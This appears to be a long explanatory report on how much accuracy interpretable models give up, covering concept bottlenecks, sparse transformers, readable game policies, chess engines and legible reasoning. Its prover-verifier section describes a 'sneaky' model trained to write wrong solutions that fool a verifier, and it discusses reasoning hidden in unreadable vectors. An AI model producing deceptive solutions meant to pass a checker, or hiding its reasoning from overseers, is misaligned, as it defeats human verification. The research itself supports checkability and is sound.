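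Another example in Sontag's slides suggests that a short list of features may be hard to find. To predict diabetes, researchers fitted a logistic regression to tens of thousands of features from insurance and laboratory records, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The model still kept 769 features. Its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a model using traditional risk factors. Of the 1,000 people the larger model ranked as most at risk, 17% developed diabetes, compared with 7% of the traditional model's top 1,000. For a programme that can help only a limited number of people, this difference is much bigger than the AUCs suggest.

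Sontag offers several reasons why neural networks gained so little over logistic regression on hospital records. Medical researchers had already devised very good features. Useful interactions probably exist, but even large datasets may be too small for a network to learn them, because the interactions are subtle and the records have many gaps and cover very different time scales. He also warns that a small advantage can disappear when hospitals change their tests or coding systems.

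Neural networks have done better than logistic regression on some hospital tasks. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Architectures for Predicting Readmission to the ICU*, the best network had an average precision of 0.331, compared with 0.257 for logistic regression. Average precision summarises what share of a model's alerts are correct across all thresholds. Networks that process events in sequence did slightly better than those that rely only on attention, which weights entries by relevance, so the order of events may have carried useful information. If so, features that describe this order might help logistic regression catch up, as they did in Pavlik and Eglington's work on students' answers.

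## How much is lost when the inputs are raw images or text?

The blood pressure column in a hospital's table means the same thing in every row, but the pixel in row 80 and column 112 of a photo may show a bird's wing in one photo and the sky in the next. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) point out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, because the columns have no natural order. They give this as the reason models that treat each feature separately remain competitive on tables. But shuffling the pixels of a photo makes it unrecognisable, because most of the information is in how they are arranged.

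Even the edge of an object is an interaction between pixels. If a light pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as −1, two neighbouring pixels have an edge between them when their product is −1. When all four combinations are equally common, this is the earlier example of y = x₁·x₂, so a GAM with one curve per pixel could not detect the edge. Adding pairs of features doesn't help much in practice, because a photo of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs and recognising a wing takes far more than two pixels.

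Words are better features than pixels because a word like "excellent" usually signals a good review wherever it appears. But "bank" has several meanings, and "not" can reverse the meaning of what follows it.

A readable model of images or text therefore needs a system that first turns the raw input into meaningful parts. Neural networks learn such parts to some extent without being explicitly trained to. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe early work by Zeiler and Fergus, who found that the first layers of an image classifier responded to edges and the later ones to increasingly complex patterns. Most interpretable image models use such a network to find the parts and a simple formula to combine them. A person can read the formula but not the network, so these models are only partly interpretable.

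### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "has a red wing" or "has a hooked beak", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A user can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct any that are wrong. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on photos of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, and on knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis.

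| Model | Birds: share misclassified | Knees: RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Black box that also learns to predict the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Concept bottleneck, both stages trained together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Concept bottleneck, stages trained separately | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The better bottleneck model is 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary black box on birds and no less accurate on knees. But the bottleneck models were also trained on concept labels, so a black box trained with the same labels is a fairer comparison. It widens the gap on birds to 3.7 points. On knees the bottleneck model is still slightly more accurate, probably because radiologists' concepts already describe most of what determines the grade.

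Labeling takes a large part of the effort. Paid online workers had marked the features in thousands of bird photos, and Koh and colleagues then cleaned up these labels by giving every photo of a species the same concepts. Few datasets come with similar labels.

Later researchers replaced the human labellers with pretrained models. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to list concepts for each category and CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, to score how well each concept fitted each image. This made it possible to build a bottleneck for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories and more than a million photos. The model was 72.0% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the black box it was built from. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) first extracted thousands of recurring patterns from CLIP's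 internal numbers, then found a word for each. Its model scored 79.5% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's numbers. The loss has shrunk to less than a percentage point, but nobody chose these concepts for the task, and some of the automatic names may be wrong.

### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains a prediction by comparing parts of an image with stored examples. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues gave each of 200 bird species ten prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training photo. The network scores how closely any part of a new photo resembles each prototype and bases its prediction on a weighted sum of those scores. A user might see that the network predicted "cardinal" because the head resembles one stored patch and the wing resembles another.

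Whether the prototype model lost accuracy depended on the underlying network. With VGG-19, it classified 78.0% of cropped bird photos correctly, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary version. With ResNet-152, the prototype model again scored 78.0%, but the ordinary version scored 81.5%. Combining three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best black-box models of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes to inspect.

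The comparison with a stored patch can also mislead, because an opaque network computes the similarity. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that barely visible changes, including those from ordinary image compression, could substantially alter the similarity scores. Two patches that both look like a red wing to a person may therefore score as similar for some other reason.

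### Hidden information in the concepts

A similar problem, called leakage, affects concept bottlenecks. Most of them pass on a score for each concept instead of a yes or no, and the exact score can carry information that the concept's name doesn't convey. Suppose a network gives "has a red wing" a score of 0.91 for cardinals and 0.94 for tanagers. The next stage can use that difference to distinguish the two species, but a user sees only that both birds have red wings.

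*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The model scored only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. On images of other digits, both answers should be no, whether the digit is odd or even. But the scores still distinguished odd from even digits better than chance.

With enough concepts, a bottleneck may not restrict the model at all. Suppose a black box ends with a list z of 512 numbers and predicts with a weighted sum wᵀz. A bottleneck computes 512 concept scores c = Az, where A is a square matrix with an inverse. Then

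wᵀz = (wᵀA⁻¹)c,

so a weighted sum of the concept scores can reproduce the black box's predictions exactly. This works whatever the concepts are called, and it works for almost any random choice of A. Equal accuracy is therefore no evidence that the named concepts are enough to make the prediction. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, propose comparing models only after limiting how many concepts contribute to each class. With five concepts per class, there is much less room for hidden information, and a person can also read the explanation.

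The bird results show how much leakage could matter. When Koh and colleagues trained the stages separately, the second stage learned from the true yes-or-no concepts, so it could not learn to exploit hidden details in the scores. That model was 6.5 points less accurate than the ordinary black box, while the model trained as a whole was 2.4 points less accurate. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, because joint training can also make the network focus on the concepts most useful for telling species apart. But if a study reports only the smaller gap, some of the accuracy it attributes to the interpretable model may come from hidden information.

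### Classifying text

The oldest readable text classifiers count words and give each word a weight. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) ran such models on several large datasets, with either 50,000 common words or 500,000 common phrases of up to five words. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) did something similar for single sentences from film reviews, with phrases of up to two words. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) tested a concept-based language model on the same four tasks and compared it with a standard fine-tuned RoBERTa. The table shows accuracy, but the test examples may differ across the studies, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little.

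| Task | Word counts | Phrase counts | Concept-based model | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry (DBpedia) | 97.4% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Positive or negative business review (Yelp) | 93.7% | 95.4% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | 89.6% | 92.4% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Positive or negative sentence (SST-2) | 81.8% | 83.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

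On encyclopedia entries, models that count phrases score only half a point below RoBERTa. An entry about a footballer contains many words that each identify the topic, so a model can classify it by adding up the evidence from each word, regardless of how the words combine. The gap is more than 11 points on film-review sentences, which are short and often depend on negation or contrast. In "never dull", for example, "never" reverses the meaning of a strongly negative word. RoBERTa also had the advantage of pretraining on a huge amount of text, while the counting models used only the training examples.

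A small gap in accuracy can again mean a large difference in error rate. On Yelp, a phrase-count model is wrong about twice as often as RoBERTa. Each weight in the phrase-count model is easy to read, but there are 500,000 for each class, too many for a person to go through. A model that used only 50 words would be properly interpretable but presumably less accurate.

The concept-based model appears to lose almost no accuracy, but this result depends partly on a correction step in its training. A language model proposes a few hundred concepts and assigns each one to a class. Another model then scores how well each training text matches each concept. Before the classifier is trained, the correction step sets a text's score to zero for every concept assigned to a class other than the correct one. The corrected scores therefore contain information about the correct label, and a network trained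 to predict them is partly learning to predict the label directly. Without this step, accuracy on AG News was about 90%, close to that of simple word counts. The correction may remove real scoring errors, but the high accuracy doesn't show that the concepts alone are sufficient.

### Language models with most weights set to zero

A general language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in any kind of text. Nobody can write a complete list of the concepts it needs, so researchers have tried to make its internal computation readable instead. Modern language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers called channels. Attention layers copy information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers combine the channels within each token. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, and a single channel often helps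 represent many unrelated concepts.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They let every weight be nonzero at first, then gradually tightened the limit, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each part of the network then has only a few connections, which discourages it from spreading a concept over many channels.

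To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could reach a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer, with everything else frozen at its average value. They called this set a circuit and measured its size by counting its connections. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, meaning one that was equally good at predicting code in general.

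The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. An early layer computes one number that detects an opening quotation mark and another that indicates its type. A much later attention layer finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal. It did, and the model closed long nested lists incorrectly, as did equally capable dense models.

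These examples are more encouraging than a typical one would be, because the team chose the three circuits it studied closely for their apparent simplicity. Each still took about a day of a researcher's work. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that the simplified description omits have another 1,217.

### The price in computing

Sparsity reduces capability when the model's size is fixed. Removing more weights made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, because this gives training more places to put each connection. A developer can therefore avoid some of the drop in capability by training a larger model.

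Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models like that one need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model break up those blocks. On one common chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Better software could reduce the extra computing, but the researchers argue that sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

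Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. They conclude that nobody will be able to train a state-of-the-art model this way. They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones, and they have connected small sparse and dense models so that changing a readable channel in the sparse model produces a matching change in the dense one.

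Finding a small circuit for a chosen task leaves open whether the rest of the network is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual feed-forward weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write short programs that identify those places. A program passed if restoring the weight only at the places it picked out recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the program picked out no more than half of the text.

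| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the cleanest comparison because they share an architecture, and between them sparsity raises the share of describable weights about sixfold. The drop from the first column to the second shows that plausible descriptions often fit only the text that inspired them. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no short description that held up. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with a large effect on predictions did have one.

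### A cheaper bottleneck

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed by making the channels readable and leaving the weights dense. Before each feed-forward layer, their model represents the token with a small selection of features from a very large list, and the layer receives only this selection. A learned list would take up a lot of memory, so the model instead calculates each feature's pattern of numbers from its position in the list, which a processor can do almost instantly.

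They trained these models on 20 billion tokens. Dense models of the same size reached about the same loss after only 3.0 billion tokens at 1.3 billion parameters, and 2.1 billion at about 200 million parameters. The readable models also took longer to process each token.

| Size | Extra training tokens | Extra time per token | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million parameters | 9.4 times | 1.47 times | 13.8 times |
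| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 times | 1.22 times | 8.2 times |

Mack and colleagues estimate that their interpretable models take 8 to 14 times as many resources to train as dense ones. They attribute the whole range to the larger model, but the upper end matches the smaller one. On two standard tests of language understanding, the larger interpretable model scored slightly higher than its dense counterpart, with 0.385 against 0.370 on one and 0.311 against 0.293 on the other.

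A developer with a fixed budget would still get a worse model by choosing the readable one, because a dense model trained on all 20 billion tokens would have a lower loss than either of them. The readability is also limited. The attention layers have no bottleneck, and automatic descriptions of the new features were less accurate than descriptions of features extracted from a dense model after training (0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891 for two extraction methods). The new features did give researchers better control, since the readable model needed fewer edits in three tests of whether editing a model's features could change its answer.

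### Transformers built from logical operations

When researchers match models on loss, an interpretable model's disadvantage can only appear as extra computing or size. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) instead kept the data, training schedule and size the same, so any disadvantage has to appear in the model's predictions. The transformers have 125 million parameters, and many of their feed-forward units compute a soft version of a logical operation on two detectors, A and B, whose values lie between 0 and 1. "A and B" is the product A·B, and "A and not B" is A·(1 − B). If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, "A and B" is 0.18 and "A and not B" is 0.72. The attention layers use the same operations on the information they copy. Extra penalties during training push the detectors towards 0 or 1, so that each one is clearly on or off.

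The next table compares an ordinary transformer with two models in which a quarter or half of the feed-forward units are logical operations. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and BLiMP tests whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the correct word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 80 is equivalent to choosing at random among 80 words.

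| Model | LAMBADA accuracy, one pass through the data | BLiMP, one pass | LAMBADA accuracy, two passes | BLiMP, two passes | LAMBADA perplexity, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.254 | 0.807 | 0.275 | 0.823 | 78.1 |
| A quarter logical | 0.247 | 0.806 | 0.264 | 0.809 | 98.2 |
| Half logical | 0.261 | 0.798 | 0.262 | 0.793 | 94.6 |

Oskin describes the readable models as being at parity with the ordinary one, which is fair for accuracy after one training pass, when one readable model is slightly ahead on LAMBADA and the other slightly behind. After two passes, both are behind on every measure, and their perplexity is 21% and 26% higher. The ordinary model gained more from the second pass, as we would expect if the logical operations add approximation error that matters more as training continues. But Oskin trained each model only once and notes that perplexity varies a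 lot between runs, so some of the gap may be chance.

These models are also only partly readable. At least half of the feed-forward units are still ordinary, and about two-thirds of the attention channels, mostly in the early layers, barely respond to the input.

In a follow-up, Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, shows how the pressure to make a model readable can backfire. The penalty that makes detectors decisive is the average of v(1 − v), where v is a detector's value. If μ is the average value, then

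average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance of v.

The penalty is zero both for a useful detector that is fully on for half of the text and fully off for the rest (0.25 − 0.25) and for a broken detector that is always off (0 − 0). Training tended to produce the broken kind. In one model, only 2% of the feed-forward detectors were both decisive and responsive to the input, and LAMBADA perplexity rose to 240. Adding a penalty for detectors that never vary lowered perplexity to 144.

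Oskin's most readable model also learns how far each unit should act as a logical operation. In it, 78% of the feed-forward detectors and 50% of the attention detectors are decisive and responsive. Its LAMBADA perplexity is about 143 after one pass through the data. The follow-up paper again reports parity with an ordinary model, but its text doesn't give that model's perplexity. The earlier paper gives 109.4 for an ordinary model of the same size, with a training setup described in the same way. If the two are comparable, the more readable model's perplexity is about 31% higher, and its accuracy is 0.232, compared with 0.254 for the ordinary model.

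In return, some predictions become much easier to explain. After "The cat is much bigger", an ordinary transformer's prediction of "than" depends on about 1,200 components. In a version of the readable model that also discourages detectors from firing together, it depends on about 15, including units that respond to words such as "longer" and "more". That version has a perplexity of 133. Predictions that depend mainly on attention still involve hundreds of components, and many units are hard to name even when they switch on and off cleanly. In the model with 78% decisive detectors, only 39% of the feed-forward units had an output that matched a recognisable category of words. Translating each layer's numbers into the form used by the final layer raised this to 65%.

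## What has it cost to make systems that act or reason readable?

A policy is a rule that turns a situation into an action. A thermostat has a one-line policy: if the room is below 19 degrees, turn on the heating. A policy for a video game reads the state of the game many times a second and outputs a joystick move each time. Researchers score a policy by its total reward over a run, or episode, such as points won or distance walked. The cost of making a policy readable is how much less reward it earns than the best neural policy.

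### Simulated robots

Some of the standard tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one, HalfCheetah, 17 numbers describe the positions and speeds of a running robot's parts, and the policy sets the force at six joints. A linear policy multiplies the 17 numbers by a 6-by-17 table of weights, so it has 102 weights.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained such tables by trial and error. Their method adds a small random change δ to the table M, runs an episode, then subtracts the same change and runs another. It does this for many random changes and moves the table towards those that earned more:

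new M = M + (α/bσ) Σ [r(M + νδ) − r(M − νδ)] δ.

Here r is the reward from an episode, ν is the size of the change, b is the number of changes used, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and α sets the size of the step. The table below compares the results with those of soft actor-critic, a leading method for training neural policies at the time. The neural scores are approximate because Mania and colleagues read them off published graphs.

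| Robot | Simulated steps | Linear policy | Neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 |

The linear policy gets more reward than the neural policy on two robots, somewhat less on a third, and less than half as much on HalfCheetah. Its lead on Walker2d is fragile because it comes from three runs that were also used to tune the settings. Training on Walker2d also failed more often. When the researchers repeated the training from 100 random starting points, only 20% of the Walker2d runs succeeded, compared with about 70% for the other robots.

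The scoring may also hide some of the lost performance. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant give a fixed bonus for every step the robot stays upright, which any competent policy collects, so two policies can have similar total scores even if one moves much better. HalfCheetah has no such bonus. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht warns that the benchmarks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. Some of the linear policies for a humanoid robot hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

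Even so, a policy with 102 weights produces a fast run, probably because its inputs are compact state variables. The simulator gives the policy each joint's exact angle and speed, so it doesn't have to infer them from a camera image.

### Atari games

Atari games test what happens without that help. In 2015 the deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play 49 of them from screen pixels, far better than earlier linear methods. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) asked how much of DQN's advantage came from the features it learned and how much from general principles that people could build into features by hand.

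The older features recorded which colours appeared in each part of the screen. Liang and colleagues added features for the relative positions of two colours, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one, wherever the pair appears on the screen. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, these features raised the linear player's average from −19.2 to 4.9, or to 10.9 with much longer training. Comparing the current screen with a slightly earlier one to detect movement raised the score to 18.9, and grouping neighbouring pixels into objects raised it to 20.1.

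With all three improvements, the median score from 24 training runs beat DQN's published score in 21 of the 49 games. The comparison is rough because DQN's developers reported a single run for each game and used the best weights from any point in training, which favors DQN. Liang and colleagues conclude that their player is probably slightly worse overall. It did worst relative to DQN in games that seem to require a view of the whole screen, such as Breakout, because the player's features cover only two objects at a time.

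This linear player is still not readable. Most of its 114.7 million possible features never occur, but the rest have too many weights for anyone to read. The experiment shows that simple features can replace much of what a network learns from pixels, but people could follow the policy only if it used far fewer of them. Later researchers have avoided the problem by using a separate program to turn each frame into a list of objects with positions and speeds.

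### Chess

A chess program gets exact inputs because a list of pieces and squares describes the position completely. The rules involve no chance, and developers can generate as many training positions as they want. With no noise and almost unlimited data, a readable evaluation can do little to reduce estimation error, so chess is a good place to look for the approximation penalty.

Stockfish, a free chess engine, looks many moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Until 2020 it calculated the score with a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts and tuned over many test games. The developers then added a small neural network that works from little more than where the pieces stand. The engine could use either the formula or the network with the same search, which makes this an unusually clean paired comparison.

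Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the version with the network won 24,193 of 60,000 fast games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63% of the points, which is a lead of 93 Elo points. With twice the thinking time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 Elo points over 40,000 games.

The gap later widened. According to the Stockfish wiki, quoted on the chess site Lichess in *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, the hand-written formula was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, which implies that the network would take about 81% of the points in games between them. The developers deleted the formula in August 2023. According to their note on the deletion, *Remove classical evaluation*, they had kept it frozen since the network arrived, so the 250-point gap compares a network that people kept improving with a formula that nobody worked on. The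 2020 figure has the opposite problem because it compares a mature formula with an early network.

Subtle interactions probably explain most of the gap. A bishop is worth less when pawns block its diagonals, but how much less depends on whether those pawns can move, which depends on other pieces. A formula needs a term for every combination that matters. Stockfish's hand-written formula had grown to about a quarter of the program's code, and its developers thought it was probably the best of its kind. Human concepts can still help a network. Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and its release notes report that these made the evaluation more accurate.

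### Copying a neural policy into a tree

Each comparison so far covers a single kind of task. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural experts in 16 environments. These were linear policies, decision trees and very small neural networks.

In their most successful methods, the researchers first recorded the expert's actions while it played and fitted a small model to them. Then the small model played, the expert supplied the action it would have taken in each situation, and the researchers refitted the model to all the data collected so far. Fitting the model only to the expert's own games worked less well, probably because a small model's mistakes lead it into situations the expert never met.

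On eight classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, the small policies almost always matched the expert. On four MuJoCo robot tasks and four Atari games with object lists as inputs, they did worse than the expert on average. Some fairly readable policies still solved Pong, which uses 20 numbers to describe the state, and HalfCheetah, which uses 17, but none solved Seaquest, which uses 180.

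A task can count as "solved" at a low score. The threshold for HalfCheetah was a reward of 3,000, well below both scores in the table above. The search also covered about 35,000 policies for the classic tasks but only 400 for Atari, so some of the Atari failures may reflect too few attempts.

Kohler and colleagues then tested which properties of an environment predict how simple its good policies are. The number of state variables was by far the most important predictor of how long a policy takes to compute an action, with 81% of the total importance. It was also the most important predictor of policy length, with 36%. These results concern the complexity of good policies, which is related to the reward lost but different from it, and 16 environments are few for such an analysis.

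The kind of readable model also matters. *ReShap* (2026) copied three neural policies for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The original policies were trained with three different methods, PPO, A2C and DQN. The next table gives each copy's reward as a percentage of the original's.

| Original policy | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
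| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it outputs one number, which the researchers convert into an action number. This treats action 2 as halfway between actions 1 and 3, although the numbering is arbitrary. Logistic regression gives each action its own score and is about as easy to read. Someone who had tried only linear regression would have blamed interpretability for a crash caused by a poor choice of model.

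The 198.4% arose instead because the DQN policy was one of the weaker originals, so it doesn't show that logistic regression would beat a good network. The result also suggests that how often a copy agrees with the original is a poor measure of how well it performs. The tree chose the same action as the DQN policy in 78.0% of situations and logistic regression in only 73.0%, yet logistic regression earned more than four times as much reward as the tree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) found the same thing in two Atari games. In RoadRunner, a tree that agreed with its original only 54.7% of the time outscored it, while in MsPacman a logistic regression with 82.9% agreement played badly.

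### Programs written by language models

A short computer program can express things that a small tree or a weighted sum cannot, such as where a ball will be five frames later. But good programs are hard to find. Training changes a neural network's weights in small steps, and each step usually changes the network's behaviour only slightly. Changing one line of a program can ruin it, so a search can't rely on small changes having small effects. Language models help by proposing whole edits that make sense.

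In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write Python programs for six Atari games, with lists of objects as inputs. After each episode, the model received a record of what had happened and the score, and revised the program. One early program for Pong moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped when it was within eight pixels. The record showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The model changed the target to

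predicted height = current height + 5 × vertical speed

and cut the tolerance to four pixels. The score rose from −8 to 18 in the next episode.

Both programs are short and readable, so those 26 points were never a cost of interpretability. They were the cost of not having found the better program. The earlier formula for the accuracy cost assumes that the analyst finds the best-fitting readable model. When the search falls short, as it did for the 1984 tree algorithm that lost 3.7 points to a smaller tree, the measured cost is

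measured cost = true cost + loss from an incomplete search.

This assumes the black box is well trained. A better search can reduce the last term to zero, but it doesn't change the approximation penalty, which is part of the true loss of accuracy.

After up to 20 episodes of revision, the programs outscored a neural policy trained with PPO for 20 million steps on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, but scored lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Ahmed and colleagues score each run by its best single episode, so one lucky game can inflate the result. In 72% of episodes, the revised program scored below the best one found so far, so the method has to keep the best program and discard the rest.

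The search took only 120 calls to the language model for all six games, and the final Pong program needed only 25,312 steps of play. The finished programs also chose actions faster than the neural policy, taking 11 millionths of a second compared with 77. Other groups report similar results on simpler tasks. For example, *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) finds programs that perform about as well as PPO on two standard control tasks.

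*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) shows that allowing more nested conditions, and therefore longer programs, produces better policies for scheduling jobs. It limits the depth to four because people struggle to understand large programs.

Psychologists have used the same kind of search to predict what people and animals will do. They traditionally write small models by hand, using a few equations to describe how a subject learns from rewards. Neural networks often predict choices better, but they don't explain them. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, had a language model repeatedly modify short programs and kept those that made the observed choices most probable. The resulting programs predicted behaviour better than the best hand-written models on data from three species learning by trial and error which choices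 were rewarded. The earlier models were therefore inaccurate at least partly because psychologists hadn't found the right equations.

Results from very small networks support the same conclusion. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with only one to four units often predicted choices better than the classical models on six such tasks, and did as well as larger networks. A network with two units carries two numbers from one choice to the next, so a researcher can plot how they change and work out the strategy. If so few numbers are enough, the advantage of large networks over the classical models can't have come from their size.

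A search that rewards accuracy may still pick a complicated program. According to *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), a thread announcing Castro and colleagues' work, the team found a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability among its own programs and chose the final ones mostly for accuracy. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) adds that a search can return different programs whose predictions are indistinguishable, which is another case of the Rashomon effect. This is a problem for a psychologist who wants to know which program resembles what the brain does, though not for someone who only wants predictions.

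In chess, the search for a better readable formula seems to have limits. Experts had tuned Stockfish's evaluation formula over many thousands of games, and the first neural networks still beat it by about 90 Elo points. But the experts tried only formulas that people had thought of. An automated search for a better formula of the same length would help to show how much of the gap is due to keeping the formula readable.

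### Solutions that others can check

People can read the text a language model produces even if they cannot follow the network that produced it. Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can check that text. Developers can train a model for legibility without restricting its internal computation, which avoids the 100 to 1,000 times more computing that weight-sparse transformers need. But the training may still make the model's answers less accurate.

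Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to reach correct final answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose a lot, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for the same problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. Before this training, people given 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones. Afterwards they were slower and made more mistakes.

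The alternative is a game between two models, a large prover that writes solutions and a small verifier that scores them. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
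3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, and both models start the next round from their original weights.

The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects any wrong solution that a similar prover could write. Over successive rounds, it took longer to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and the helpful prover became more accurate. By the end, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could check the original model's. The prover was substantially more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

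The size of the verifier affected both accuracy and legibility. Verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute gave similar results. When the verifier was ten times smaller than the smallest of these, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard for people to read, perhaps because a verifier that large has little need for clear steps.

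The experiment may overstate how much accuracy is lost by making solutions readable. The same network was trained to write both correct and incorrect solutions, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped near the end of each round, possibly because learning to write wrong solutions interfered with writing right ones. The prover also had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason however it likes and training a second to turn the result into a clear proof. That could preserve all of the accuracy and require only the extra computing for a second model. A reader could then check the answer but would not learn how the first model had reached it.

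School mathematics may be a favourable case for readable reasoning. The problems are fairly easy and have standard solutions, so a clear solution is rarely much harder to find than an unclear one. Requiring clear solutions could reduce accuracy more on harder problems.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Language models usually answer hard questions more accurately if they write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. Writing is a narrow channel. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, while the network's internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A latent reasoning model skips the writing. As *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) sets out, a common design takes the internal state h at one step and feeds it back as the next input,

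next input = g(h),

where g either leaves h unchanged or is a small learned function. After a fixed number of such steps, the model goes back to producing words and gives its answer. Nobody can read the steps in between, so the difference in performance between the two approaches is a price for readable reasoning.

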